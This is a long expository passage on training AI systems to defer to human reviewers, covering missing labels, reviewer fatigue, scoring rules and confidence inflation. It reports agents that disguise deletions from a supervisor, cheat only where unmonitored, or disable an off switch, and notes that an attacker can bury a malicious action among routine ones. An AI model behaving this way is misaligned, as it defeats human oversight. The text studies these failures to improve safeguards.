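Developers often keep adjusting a system after release, by moving its threshold or retraining it on records of its use. These records contain people's verdicts on the cases the system deferred, but much less about the cases it handled alone. People also approve requests out of habit, and supervisors sometimes stop an action while the system is still learning. All of this can teach a system to defer too rarely, even if the designer has correctly weighed the harm from errors against the effort of review.

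### Missing labels

Suppose an insurer's software pays simple claims itself and passes doubtful ones to an adjuster. Each of the adjuster's decisions is a *label*, a record of the right answer that developers can use in later training. A claim the software pays itself gets no label unless someone happens to find a mistake. If the software defers less, it makes more mistakes and its developers see fewer of them. In the earlier example with p spread evenly between 0 and 1, lowering the threshold from 0.89 to 0.67 cuts the errors that a perfect reviewer would catch from 49.4 to 44.4 per 100 cases, and the other five become wrong actions that nobody reviews.

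*The Selective Labels Problem* describes this gap in bail decisions. A court finds out whether a defendant fails to appear only if a judge releases that defendant. Because judges choose whom to release, the defendants with known outcomes are not a random sample, and an algorithm's record on them is a poor guide to how it would do on the rest. Bail labels come from acting, whereas a system that defers gets its labels by holding back, but in both cases past decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, calls this the core problem in evaluating systems for high-stakes work, because the data come from the same decision process that developers want to improve.

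In *Apple tasting*, Long, Helmbold and Littlestone (2000) studied a version in which the learner makes decisions one after another. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) explains the name with the example of a packaging plant, where a learner looks at each apple and decides whether to taste it. Only tasting reveals whether the apple is rotten, but tasting a good apple wastes it. Similarly, a system that escalates must use a person's time to learn the right answer.

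A later paper, *Apple Tasting: Combinatorial Dimensions and Minimax Rates*, works out how much the missing feedback matters when some rule available to the learner is always right. Over T cases, the best learner's expected number of mistakes stays constant, grows like √T or grows like T. The √T outcome can't occur when the learner sees a label for every case. On some problems, therefore, a learner that could stop making mistakes after a fixed number if it saw every label will keep making them if it sees labels only for the cases it chooses to check.

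### How a lucky start can end the reviews

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study a language model that sends doubtful answers to experts through a queue. The system learns whether an answer was right only if it defers the query, and only after an expert gets to it. The best threshold is Chow's rule with a larger review cost,

τ = 1 − M/c_e,

where M is the price of the review plus the expected cost of the delay it adds to the queue. In their main experiments, an error cost 1, a review cost 0.25 and each waiting query cost 0.03 per round. Without a queue the threshold would be 0.75. With experts who finished a review in only 35% of rounds, it never rose above 0.69, and it fell further as the queue grew.

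For each question, the model generates 20 answers, and the share that agree serves as its confidence. The system has to learn from the experts' labels how often the model is right at each level of confidence. An obvious method, averaging the labels so far, can fail badly.

If a model gets a group of cases right 80% of the time and the threshold is 0.89, the system should defer all of them. After ten reviews, however, there is a 38% chance that nine or ten of the answers were right. The estimated accuracy is then at least 0.90, so the system stops deferring these cases, receives no more labels and never corrects the estimate. If the model is instead right 95% of the time but does worse in the first few reviews, the error does less harm because the system keeps deferring and the new labels raise the estimate.

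Saketos and colleagues ran the averaging method 100 times on each of nine combinations of model and question set, with 100,000 queries per run. In every combination, runs that deferred less tended to lose more, with correlations between −0.85 and −0.95. For one small model on mathematics problems, runs deferred between 15% and 31% of queries, and their losses compared with the best policy ranged from 11 to 10,658, where one wrong answer counts as a loss of 1.

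The proposed remedy is to act on the lowest accuracy that the labels so far make plausible. With 100,000 queries and a threshold of 0.89, the system would need about 120 right answers in a row before it stopped deferring a group of cases. This cautious method cut the small model's average loss from 1,141 to 299. The luckiest run of the averaging method lost much less than that, so caution can increase the loss. Trusting the model's confidence lost only 102, because the confidence was nearly calibrated on those problems. On medical exam questions, where a larger model's confidence was almost uninformative, trusting it lost 2,579 and the cautious method lost 100. The simulated experts were always right, so the labels were never misleading.

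Labelling every case doesn't entirely remove the danger. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that always sees the true outcome but sees an expert's answer only if it pays for it. One example is a weather model that tracks daily changes well but always forecasts too high. Its answers are valuable once the learner knows how much to subtract. Before then, they look too inaccurate to be worth the fee, so the learner may stop buying them and never learn the correction. The paper's method therefore gives a bonus to experts whose corrected answers could still turn out to be good.

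Reinforcement learning has a related limit, because it can reward only the actions that an agent tries. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) examines whether agents give up a familiar action when the evidence turns against it. Reinforcement learning generally improved these decisions, making agents switch more when switching helped and less when it didn't. But when the researchers made switching rare in the model's initial training data, reinforcement learning made it rarer still. An agent that almost never asks permission could stop asking altogether in the same way, much as Jha and colleagues' Granite model, which rarely abstained on mathematics problems, stopped abstaining on them entirely.

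### Random review

A more direct remedy is to have people review a random sample of the cases that the system would have handled alone. The sample has to be fairly large. If the system is wrong in 2% of these cases, the chance that 100 random checks find no error at all is

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13.

About one team in eight would find no errors. A team would need 149 checks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If 100 checks find no errors, that is good evidence only that the error rate is below about 3%.

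That may be enough when an error is as bad as nine reviews, since acting is then worthwhile with up to an 11% chance of error. But an error can be as bad as 1,000 reviews, as in the earlier example of a command that deletes a project's source code. The limit is then 0.1%, and it takes far more evidence, about 3,000 clean checks, to show that the error rate is below it.

Developers can also miss a bad threshold if they look only at the average error rate. With p spread evenly and a threshold of 0.67, the system is wrong in 17% of the cases it handles, but in 33% of those just above the threshold. To decide whether to move the threshold, developers need the error rate for the cases nearest to it. They can check those cases more often, provided they record each case's chance of being picked. If reviewers see every deferred case and one in 100 of the others, each non-deferred case they review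 should count 100 times when developers combine the two sets.

Statistical adjustment is a poor substitute for these checks. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* discusses why the standard corrections for biased samples often fail in this setting, even when the data include everything that influenced the past decisions. One difficulty is that the usual correction gives extra weight to labelled cases that resemble the unlabelled ones, but a system that never defers above a fixed threshold has no labelled cases above it. The paper proposes using the consistency of experts' decisions to make up for some of the missing outcomes. That makes sense when experts agree because they know the answer, but reviewers of an agent's requests may agree mainly because they have stopped reading them.

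### Approval by habit

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval. They object much more often when asked about the work as a whole than about a single action. People probably find a plan easier to judge than a single command, and they see fewer plans. They may also reject a plan because they would prefer another approach, so the gap doesn't measure carelessness.

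By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had also created a rule that lets some shell commands run without a permission prompt. Anthropic found that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for programs such as Python, which can run almost anything. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks switched off.

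#### The study of 1,053 testers

To test how well people review commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew that they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it was harmless because only the text had changed.

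The testers caught the dangerous command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, in which a separate classifier screens each command, blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers blocked only six that the check allowed, so the two together would have caught 943, about half a percentage point more than the check alone.

People also caught fewer of the dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed the same. Some of this drop may come from differences between testers, since people who click through prompts quickly would reach 50 sooner.

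The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own code, so the study may understate how carefully people check commands that could hurt them. Anthropic also makes the automated check, so it had a reason to want the check to do better. Each session had a single planted danger, and the comparison counts missed dangers but not safe commands blocked by mistake. Even so, a gap of 75 percentage points is hard to explain by the setting alone.

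#### What approvals teach

Suppose an agent is right in 80% of the actions it asks about, and its developers treat every approval as a sign that the action was right. If reviewers approve all the right actions and catch a share h of the wrong ones, the approval rate is

0.8 + 0.2·(1 − h) = 1 − 0.2h.

The first term counts the right actions, and the second counts the wrong ones that reviewers miss.

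| Wrong actions that reviewers catch | Approval rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 80% |
| 17% (early in a session) | 96.6% |
| 13.6% (all testers) | 97.3% |
| 5% (after 50 or more prompts) | 99.0% |

With a threshold of 0.89, the agent should not act alone on any of these cases. But in every row except the first, the approval rate is above the threshold, so a system trained on approvals learns that asking was unnecessary. Reviewers would have to catch more than 56% of the wrong actions for the approval rate to fall below the threshold. As reviewers tire, the agent's apparent accuracy rises from 96.6% to 99.0%, although its actions have not improved.

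If reviewers catch only 13.6% of wrong actions, Claude Code's 97% approval rate is compatible with an agent that gets one action in five wrong, though the true error rate is probably far lower. Random review by such inattentive reviewers doesn't establish the error rate either. If 2% of actions are wrong, 100 random checks will find no errors 76% of the time.

The Off-Switch Game showed that it may not be worth asking a reviewer who rarely objects. But the agent would be wrong to conclude from the lack of objections that its action is safe. This mistake matters if the agent could drop the action or ask a better reviewer.

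Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they decide on permission requests. They advise against treating repeated approvals as evidence of a stable preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue. They also recommend letting users say whether they are rejecting one action or a whole approach, which would make each refusal a more useful label.

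Salerno and colleagues describe two systems that learn from past decisions. Hedwig uses developers' decisions and feedback to adjust when a coding agent seeks their input, and the other system predicts which requests for data a user would allow. They also cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Policies that the users wrote themselves blocked less overreach than either approving each action or having a model review them. People had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions, so a system that learned from those approvals would have learned to overreach.

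### Limited attention

If reviewers tire, a system that asks them more often gets worse answers. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a reviewer who makes no mistakes for the first C reviews. After that, each review lowers the reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. Turan applied the model to 125 hand-labelled actions by coding agents, many chosen to be hard to judge, and varied the share that an automated guard escalated.

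| Reviews before fatigue (C) | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything is never the safest choice, because routine requests use up the reviewer's attention and leave less for dangerous ones. An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. With C at 25, if the guard escalates 88% of routine actions, the attack succeeds 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. If the guard escalates only 26%, the reviewer doesn't begin to tire until after about 100 harmless actions.

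Turan acknowledges that these results follow from the assumed fatigue curve, and the study had no human participants. The assumption that a fresh reviewer is perfect looks much too generous, since Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. If real reviewers are like them, asking less often would recover only a little of the lost safety. The threshold still affects the data available to a system that learns from reviews, because asking too rarely produces few labels and asking too often makes them unreliable.

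### Overrides during training

A supervisor who stops an action both labels it and changes the system's experience. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and a person then shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns 0. Going outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although the person only meant to protect it from the rain.

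Orseau and Armstrong call an agent *safely interruptible* if interruptions don't bias what it learns in this way. It should come to act as if nobody will interrupt it again, however often people have done so before. Their definition treats an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's behaviour instead of an event in its surroundings. Interruptions can become nearly certain over time, but early on the agent must sometimes finish uninterrupted to learn what its actions lead to.

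Whether an agent is safely interruptible depends on how it learns. *Q-learning* estimates the value of each action as the reward it brings plus the value of the best action that could follow. *Sarsa* instead adds the value of the action that actually followed, so a supervisor who forces the next action changes Sarsa's estimate but not Q-learning's. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible, given enough exploration, and that Sarsa needs a small modification.

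*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the analysis to any rule that replaces an agent's chosen action with another. It distinguishes two ways an agent can avoid such a rule: steering toward situations where the rule doesn't apply, or changing its behaviour so that the rule isn't triggered.

In a small example, an agent chooses between cleaning up a monitored server and an unmonitored one. Cleaning up the unmonitored one earns a reward of 6. On the monitored server, deleting files with a plain command earns 10, but a supervisor stops half of these deletions, which then earn 0. The agent can also hide the deletion in a script, which the supervisor never recognizes, but this earns only 9 because it takes extra work.

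| Learning method | Value it assigns to the monitored server | What the agent learns to do | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 10 | Deletes openly on the monitored server | 5 |
| Sarsa | 5 | Moves to the unmonitored server | 6 |
| Direct search for the highest reward | 9 | Hides the deletion in a script | 9 |

Q-learning values the plain deletion command by the reward it earns when it isn't stopped, so the agent keeps trying the command and getting stopped. A Sarsa agent also prefers the plain command once it is on the server, but it takes the stops into account when deciding where to go. Direct search compares the total reward of whole policies, so it finds the one that disguises the deletion.

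Langlois and Everitt saw the same three behaviours in a test where agents could do a task in a simulation or in reality. Both versions had a flaw that agents could exploit for extra reward, and the real task gave more reward. Before the real task, a supervisor ran the agent's policy in the simulation and aborted the task if the agent cheated there. Q-learning agents chose the real task, cheated in both versions and were caught. Sarsa agents stayed in the simulation, where nobody checked them. Agents trained by evolution strategies, which search directly for policies with high reward, behaved honestly in the simulation and cheated in reality. Each method gave the same result in all 100 runs.

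Langlois and Everitt call the Q-learning agents arguably the best of these, despite their low reward, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor. But ignoring modifications was a drawback in another test, where an agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. The Q-learning agents drank it because they ignored this change to their actions too. The agents that avoided the whisky were the ones that learned to disable their off switch.

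### Overrides in current training

Developers usually train language-model agents by policy gradient, which raises the expected reward of whole episodes, the same objective that led to the hidden script. Whether a method ignores modifications depends on the quantity it optimizes. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) lists policy gradient and Sarsa among the methods that must be changed to be safely interruptible, and attributes this to their being *on-policy*, meaning that they learn from the behaviour they are currently following. However, Langlois and Everitt show that one on-policy version of Sarsa ignores modifications just as Q-learning does.

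For a language model, a blocked command usually appears as a message in the transcript, and the model learns from it as it would from any other obstacle. If the gate is on during training and finished tasks are rewarded, training reinforces whatever finishes the task without being blocked, whether that is a safer command or a disguised one. Langlois and Everitt tested small agents in simple worlds, so their results don't show how often a large model would find a disguise. But they cite an experiment by Saunders and others in which an agent learned to fool a trained filter on its actions.

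Orseau and Armstrong warn that leaving blocked episodes out of the training data is likely to introduce its own bias. In the earlier example, a deletion is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1. If a supervisor stops every harmful deletion and developers discard those episodes, all the remaining deletions earned +10, so the agent learns that deleting is always right. Giving the agent the reward it would have earned without the interruption can work for the robot in the rain, where the interruption has nothing to do with the quality of its work. This works badly when a refusal means the action was wrong, because the agent should learn from the refusal.

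Scoring a blocked action as 0 creates a different problem, because the agent learns to rely on the supervisor to catch its mistakes. With a perfect supervisor, acting without asking is worth 9, while asking first is worth 8 if each question subtracts 1 point. If the agent later works without a supervisor, acting without asking is worth only 4. Developers could instead apply the full −50 penalty whenever a supervisor has to stop a harmful deletion that the agent did not ask about, and no penalty when a person refuses a request. Acting without asking would then be worth 4 during training too, and asking would still be worth 8. However, the penalty applies only to deletions that the supervisor recognizes, so an agent that can hide a deletion in a script still gains by doing so.

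## Training a confidence report and setting the threshold afterwards

A designer can leave the choice to defer out of training. During training, the model answers every question and estimates the probability that its answer is right, and the reward scores both the answer and the estimate. The model's operators choose a threshold only after training, then defer any answer whose estimate falls below it.

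One model can then serve users with different stakes. A homework site could set the threshold at 0.50 and a clinic at 0.99 using the same weights, whereas Mohamadi and colleagues mostly trained a separate model for each penalty. The design also avoids the collapse into constant abstention, because a model that can't abstain during training keeps getting feedback on its answers. Both advantages depend on the model reporting its confidence honestly.

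### Why the Brier score rewards the true belief

A proper scoring rule is a way of scoring stated probabilities under which the true belief earns the best expected score. The most common one in this work is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. If the model reports q, and Y is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, the model loses (q − Y)². With a true chance p of being right, the average loss is

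p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The report affects only the (q − p)² term, which is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. A model that is right 80% of the time and reports 0.80 has an average loss of 0.16. If it reports 0.95, its average loss rises to 0.1825, and the extra 0.0225 is the square of the 0.15 overstatement.

Many reasonable-looking rules lack this property. Suppose the model's loss were the absolute difference between q and Y. Its average loss would be p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. Whenever p is above one half, this is lowest at q = 1, so training would push the model to report certainty.

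The Brier score also suits cases where the operators have not yet chosen a threshold. Suppose an error costs 1, a review costs c, and every value of c from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If the operators apply Chow's rule to the report, their average cost exceeds that of a perfect report by (q − Y)²/2, which is half the Brier loss.

This even weighting puts too little weight on very high thresholds. At a threshold of 0.99, a case with p = 0.97 should go to a person, but reporting it as 0.99 adds only 0.0004 to the Brier loss. The logarithmic score, which is −log q for a right answer and −log(1 − q) for a wrong one, would add about 0.013, but it has a worse problem on hard questions.

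### Why correctness needs its own reward

A model that reports its true probability p of being right still loses p(1 − p) on average under the Brier score. This loss is largest when p is one half and zero when the answer is certain to be right or wrong. If the model is right 30% of the time on a question, it loses 0.21 on average. It could lose nothing by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting a confidence of 0. Che and colleagues show that a calibrated model scored only by the Brier score gains by becoming less accurate on any question where p is below one half.

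The remedy is to add a reward α for a right answer. The average reward for an honest model is then αp − p(1 − p), which is p² when α = 1 and p + p² when α = 2.

| Chance of being right | Brier score only | Brier, α = 1 | Brier, α = 2 | Log score, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.09 | 0.01 | 0.11 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 | 0.39 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.19 |
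| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 1.71 | 0.57 |

With α = 1, a more accurate answer always gets a higher reward, but the gain is tiny when confidence is near zero. A model that has settled on wrong answers with a confidence of 0 has no incentive to switch to right ones. Che and colleagues therefore recommend an α above 1.

With the log score and α = 1, a model with less than about a 65% chance of being right gets a higher expected reward by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong. Damani, Puri and colleagues prove in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) that no finite reward for correctness removes this problem, because the log score's penalties have no upper limit. Any bounded proper scoring rule avoids it if the reward for correctness is large enough.

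The failure appeared in a guessing game. A model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It could give an invalid answer, −1, if it was very unsure. Trained with the log score, the model answered −1 with a confidence of 0 nearly every time. Trained with the Brier score, it was right 34.4% of the time and almost perfectly calibrated. On ordinary factual questions, though, the log score didn't cause this failure and did only slightly worse than the Brier score. The game's prompt had pointed out the invalid answer, which probably made it easier for the model to find.

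### Experiments with trained reports

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have reason for doubt. The model wrote out its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1. The reward was 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier loss of the stated confidence.

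The table compares this reward with several alternatives. *Calibration error* is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, after sorting answers into bands by confidence.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
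| Correctness, with a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness, with 0.5 for abstaining | 62.1% | 0.31 | 54.0% | 0.35 |
| Correctness plus Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Brier only | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The last row shows the failure that the algebra predicts. The researchers took a model that already answered 63% of questions correctly and trained it further on the Brier score alone. It learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which made it perfectly calibrated but useless. When they applied the same score only to the words of the analysis and the confidence, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and the calibration error was 0.08.

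The reward for abstaining did little to improve calibration. It teaches a model to judge whether each question falls above or below a single threshold. That is enough if the threshold stays fixed, but an operator who may change it later needs confidence reports that are accurate at every level.

The improvement is less certain outside the training data. If all of the 0.21 calibration error on the other datasets were overconfidence, a gate set at 0.89 would let through cases with a true p of 0.68, which is close to the threshold produced by a reward that counted one error in three. The improvement also varied by model. Compared with training on correctness alone, the same training cut calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B.

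Operators can partly check for overconfidence without labels. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question and added up the average confidence in each distinct answer. At most one answer can be right, so the sum should not exceed 1. The sum stayed close to 1 on HotpotQA but often went above 1 on unfamiliar data.

Che and colleagues tested the design on the question mixture that had made Qwen2.5 models stop answering. They used α = 2 and set the threshold at 0.82 after training. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, coverage rose from 0.47 to about 0.8, accuracy rose from 0.43 to 0.69, and Brier loss fell from 0.27 to 0.22. The 7-billion-parameter model ended with coverage of 0.98, accuracy of 0.94 and Brier loss of 0.05, though they ran it only once. In their simulations with a strong internal signal, the best policy answered 46.9% of questions. This design answered 44.2%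 and obtained 97% of the available reward.

These runs are good evidence that the design keeps a model answering, but weaker evidence that the reports separate easy questions from hard ones. At an accuracy of 0.69, reporting 0.69 for every question would give a Brier loss of 0.21, so the higher accuracy alone could explain the lower loss. The smaller model's coverage was still too low, since its true accuracy on the questions used to measure coverage was above 0.9. A simple linear readout computed the confidence from the model's internal state after the model had read the question, so the model didn't state its confidence in words.

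### Whether stated confidence means correctness

Confidence stated in words may behave differently. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence. In a separate step, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". The models didn't know about this choice when they rated their confidence.

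The ratings predicted the later choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right. Prediction was scored as the chance that a rating ranks a random pair correctly, for instance by giving a right answer a higher number than a wrong one. Across 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and rating format, this score averaged 16 percentage points higher for the choice than for correctness. Confidence computed from the probabilities a model gave to the possible answers showed no such gap.

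The gap alone proves little, because an honest report could also produce one. If a perfectly calibrated model had beliefs spread evenly between 0 and 1 and committed whenever its belief passed a threshold, its reports would rank choices correctly 100% of the time but correctness only 83% of the time, a gap of 17 points. Kumaran recognizes this problem and runs a further test. In the four models that didn't reason before answering, he removed the part of each rating that the answer probabilities could explain. The remainder still ranked choices correctly 64% of the time in the median case, but it ranked correctness only 49% of the time, no better than chance.

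This test assumes that the answer probabilities contain nearly all of a model's evidence about whether it is right. That is doubtful for reasoning models, whose stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than the probabilities did in four of seven comparisons. Internal evidence from one model, Gemma 4, supports Kumaran's reading more directly. Rankings based on its internal state just after answering, before any mention of abstaining, were correct 94% of the time for whether it would later abstain and 66% of the time for whether its answer was right.

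If Kumaran is right, a gate that reads an ordinary model's stated confidence mostly measures the model's inclination to act. Task reward may already have shifted that inclination, which would make the gate a poor check on it. But Kumaran tested existing models and did not train them to report confidence accurately. On HotpotQA, training with Damani and colleagues' reward raised the chance that stated confidence ranked a right answer above a wrong one from 50% to 69%. Kumaran's finding is therefore a strong reason not to set a threshold on untrained confidence reports, but a weaker reason not to train models to give them. Nobody has yet run Kumaran's test on a model trained with a proper score.

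Answer probabilities can't fully replace trained confidence reports. In Damani and colleagues' model trained only on correctness, these probabilities ranked HotpotQA answers slightly better than the trained reports did, at 72%, but they were far too high. The model usually settles on an answer while reasoning, so when it writes the answer down, it gives those words a probability close to 1.

### Errors that the grader misses

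A proper score trains the model to predict Y, which in practice is whether the grader marks the answer correct. If automated tests miss two errors in three, an answer with a true probability p of 0.70 of being correct passes them 90% of the time, so a report of 0.90 has the highest expected score. A threshold of 0.89 lets that answer through. With this threshold, the system acts whenever p is above 0.67, as it would if training had set the threshold using a reward that counted only one error in three.

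Setting the threshold after training therefore corrects a wrong penalty for errors but does nothing about errors that nobody detects. As with an incomplete reward, a simple correction works only if the operators know how often the tests miss errors and that rate is the same everywhere. Language-model graders add another problem, because a grader that sometimes credits hedged answers weakens the incentive for honesty in proportion to how often it does so. Che and colleagues warn of this and limit their claims to answers that a program can check.

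### How the incentive to inflate reports returns

The design works because nothing in training depends on whether the report passes the threshold. Suppose a developer later trains the model with the gate switched on, at a threshold of 0.8, and pays a bonus of 0.1 whenever the model gets to act. The Brier score has a weight of 1. For a belief p below 0.8, reporting 0.8 instead of p adds (0.8 − p)² to the Brier loss and earns the bonus, so it pays when

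(0.8 − p)² < 0.1, or p > 0.48.

The system reports 0.8 for every belief from 0.48 to 0.8. The operators think they are accepting an error rate of at most 20%, but it can be as high as 52%. Raising the threshold to 0.85 after training would defer these cases, but also those with a true p of 0.8 to 0.85, and the reports no longer distinguish a belief of 0.5 from one of 0.8.

Increasing the Brier weight narrows the band slowly, because the band's width is the square root of the ratio of the bonus to the weight. The band starts at 0.70 with a weight of 10 and at 0.77 with a weight of 100. A cluster of reports exactly at the threshold is a warning sign.

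If the reward for acting reflects the true costs and the gate is set at τ*, the model has no incentive to exaggerate its confidence. It has one when the reward implies a lower threshold than the gate enforces. The running example has an error cost of 9, a review cost of 1 and a gate at 0.89. If the reward counts only one error in three and the Brier weight is 1, the model reports 0.89 for every belief from about 0.68 to 0.89, so the Brier score does little to prevent exaggeration.

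If a developer must train with the gate on, drawing the threshold at random from 0 to 1 in each episode does less damage. A higher report then raises the chance of the bonus smoothly, and the report that earns the most is p + 0.05, up to a maximum of 1. Operators can correct for this by subtracting 0.05, but they can't correct a band of identical reports this way. Removing the score for part of the range does more harm. When Che and colleagues held the Brier score constant for reports below the threshold in simulations, confidence moved to the threshold, and the resulting decisions were never better than with the full score and sometimes worse.

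Economists have studied this problem in experts who have a stake in the decision they advise on. In Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2012), a company asks a division head how likely a new product is to be in high demand, and funds its development if the reported probability is above a threshold. The division head gains influence if the project goes ahead. Boutilier proves that the company gets honest forecasts if it pays by a proper scoring rule and deducts whatever the expert gains from the decision.

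An explicit bonus of 0.1 can be offset by deducting 0.1 whenever the model gets to act, which amounts to removing the bonus. Indirect gains are harder to deduct. If acting now raises an agent's chance of finishing a task from 0.3 to 0.5, and finishing earns 1, then acting is worth 0.2 even without an explicit bonus. That is enough to make the agent overstate its confidence whenever its belief is between 0.35 and 0.8. Boutilier shows that rough knowledge of the expert's stake limits misreporting but doesn't eliminate it. Under the Brier score, underestimating the stake by only 0.01 leaves a range of beliefs 0.1 wide in which the expert still gains by misreporting.

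### Forecasts that determine which outcomes anyone sees

A model can have reason to inflate its report even without a bonus if the report determines whether anyone learns the outcome. When an agent defers a deletion and the user says no, the deletion never happens, and there may be nothing to score. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and such cases score 0. If cases with a known outcome score 1 − (q − Y)², a report of 0.8 earns at least 0.36, so the model does best to report at least 0.8 on every case. If they score −(q − Y)², the score is never above zero, so the model does best to stay below the threshold unless it is certain. The constant 1 makes no difference when every case is scored, but here it determines whether the system never defers or almost always does.

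*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) studies this problem for experts who forecast the results of several possible actions. In one example, a manager will hire whichever of two developers has the higher forecast chance of finishing a project on time. The current forecasts are 60% for A and 80% for B, and the manager pays experts for improving the forecast about the person hired. An expert who believes the true figures are 70% for A and 80% for B earns nothing by being honest, because the manager will hire B, whose forecast was already right. The expert can instead raise A's forecast to 70% and push B's below that, so that the manager hires A and pays for the correction to A's forecast.

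Othman and Sandholm had already shown that if the manager in such a market picks the action with the best forecast, no scoring rule makes honest forecasting best for every expert. Chen and colleagues prove that strict incentives for honesty require every action to have some chance of being taken, whatever the forecasts. When that condition is met, dividing each score by the probability of the action taken restores those incentives. A gate could carry out one in 20 of the actions that it would normally defer and multiply their scores by 20. On average, the model would face the same incentives as if every outcome were visible.

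Some actions, such as deleting a production database, are too harmful to take even one time in 20 to keep a forecaster honest. Rarer tests also require larger multipliers, which would make training noisier. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes scoring forecasts of something observable that stands in for the outcome, so that the decision maker can always choose the best action. For a coding agent, the stand-in could be a careful reviewer's verdict or the result of running the command on a copy of the files, though the report would then predict the stand-in, including any errors in it. Training on questions with known answers requires neither random tests nor stand-ins, because the trainer can grade every response.

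### Thresholds fixed on held-out data

Operators who don't trust the reports enough to apply Chow's rule directly can choose the threshold by testing it on labelled cases the model hasn't trained on. Geifman and El-Yaniv developed a method of this kind, selection with guaranteed risk, in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). The operator sets a tolerable error rate and an acceptable chance that the guarantee is false. The method then searches for a threshold that lets the system handle as many cases as possible while keeping the error rate on them, plus a margin for sampling error, within the limit.

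The allowance is easiest to see when the test finds no errors. By the same calculation as for random review, 59 cases without an error are enough to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. If the test finds one error, it needs 93 cases. A good system can easily fail the 59-case test. With a true error rate of 2%, it would get through all 59 without an error only 30% of the time.

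Trying many candidate models on the same cases weakens the evidence. A model with a 5% error rate has nearly a 5% chance of passing the 59-case test by luck. If a developer tests 100 such models and their errors are unrelated, there is a 99% chance that at least one will pass. To keep the overall risk at 5%, each model's chance of a lucky pass must be at most 0.05/100, which requires 149 error-free cases. This number grows slowly, reaching 238 for 10,000 models. But the correction requires a list of candidates fixed in advance. If training itself uses the results on the held-out cases, there is no such list, and the developer needs new cases.

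A guarantee on the average error rate can also permit bad individual decisions. In the earlier mix, where four cases in five have p = 0.99 and the rest are spread evenly, a system can lower its threshold to 0.38 and still be wrong in only 5% of the cases it handles, because the easy cases bring down the average. If an error costs 9 and a review costs 1, the cost per case is 0.49, nearly double the 0.26 at the right threshold. Checking the cases just above the threshold, as in random review, would reveal the bad decisions.

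*Conformal abstention*, which Abbasi Yadkori and others applied to language models in 2024, gives a different guarantee. It builds on conformal risk control, which Doku explains limits the average of a loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold changes. The number of wrong actions among all cases, including deferred ones, meets this condition because raising the threshold never increases that number. The error rate among handled cases can rise with the threshold, so it does not meet the condition.

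For a limit of 5%, the operator takes the lowest threshold at which

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ 0.05,

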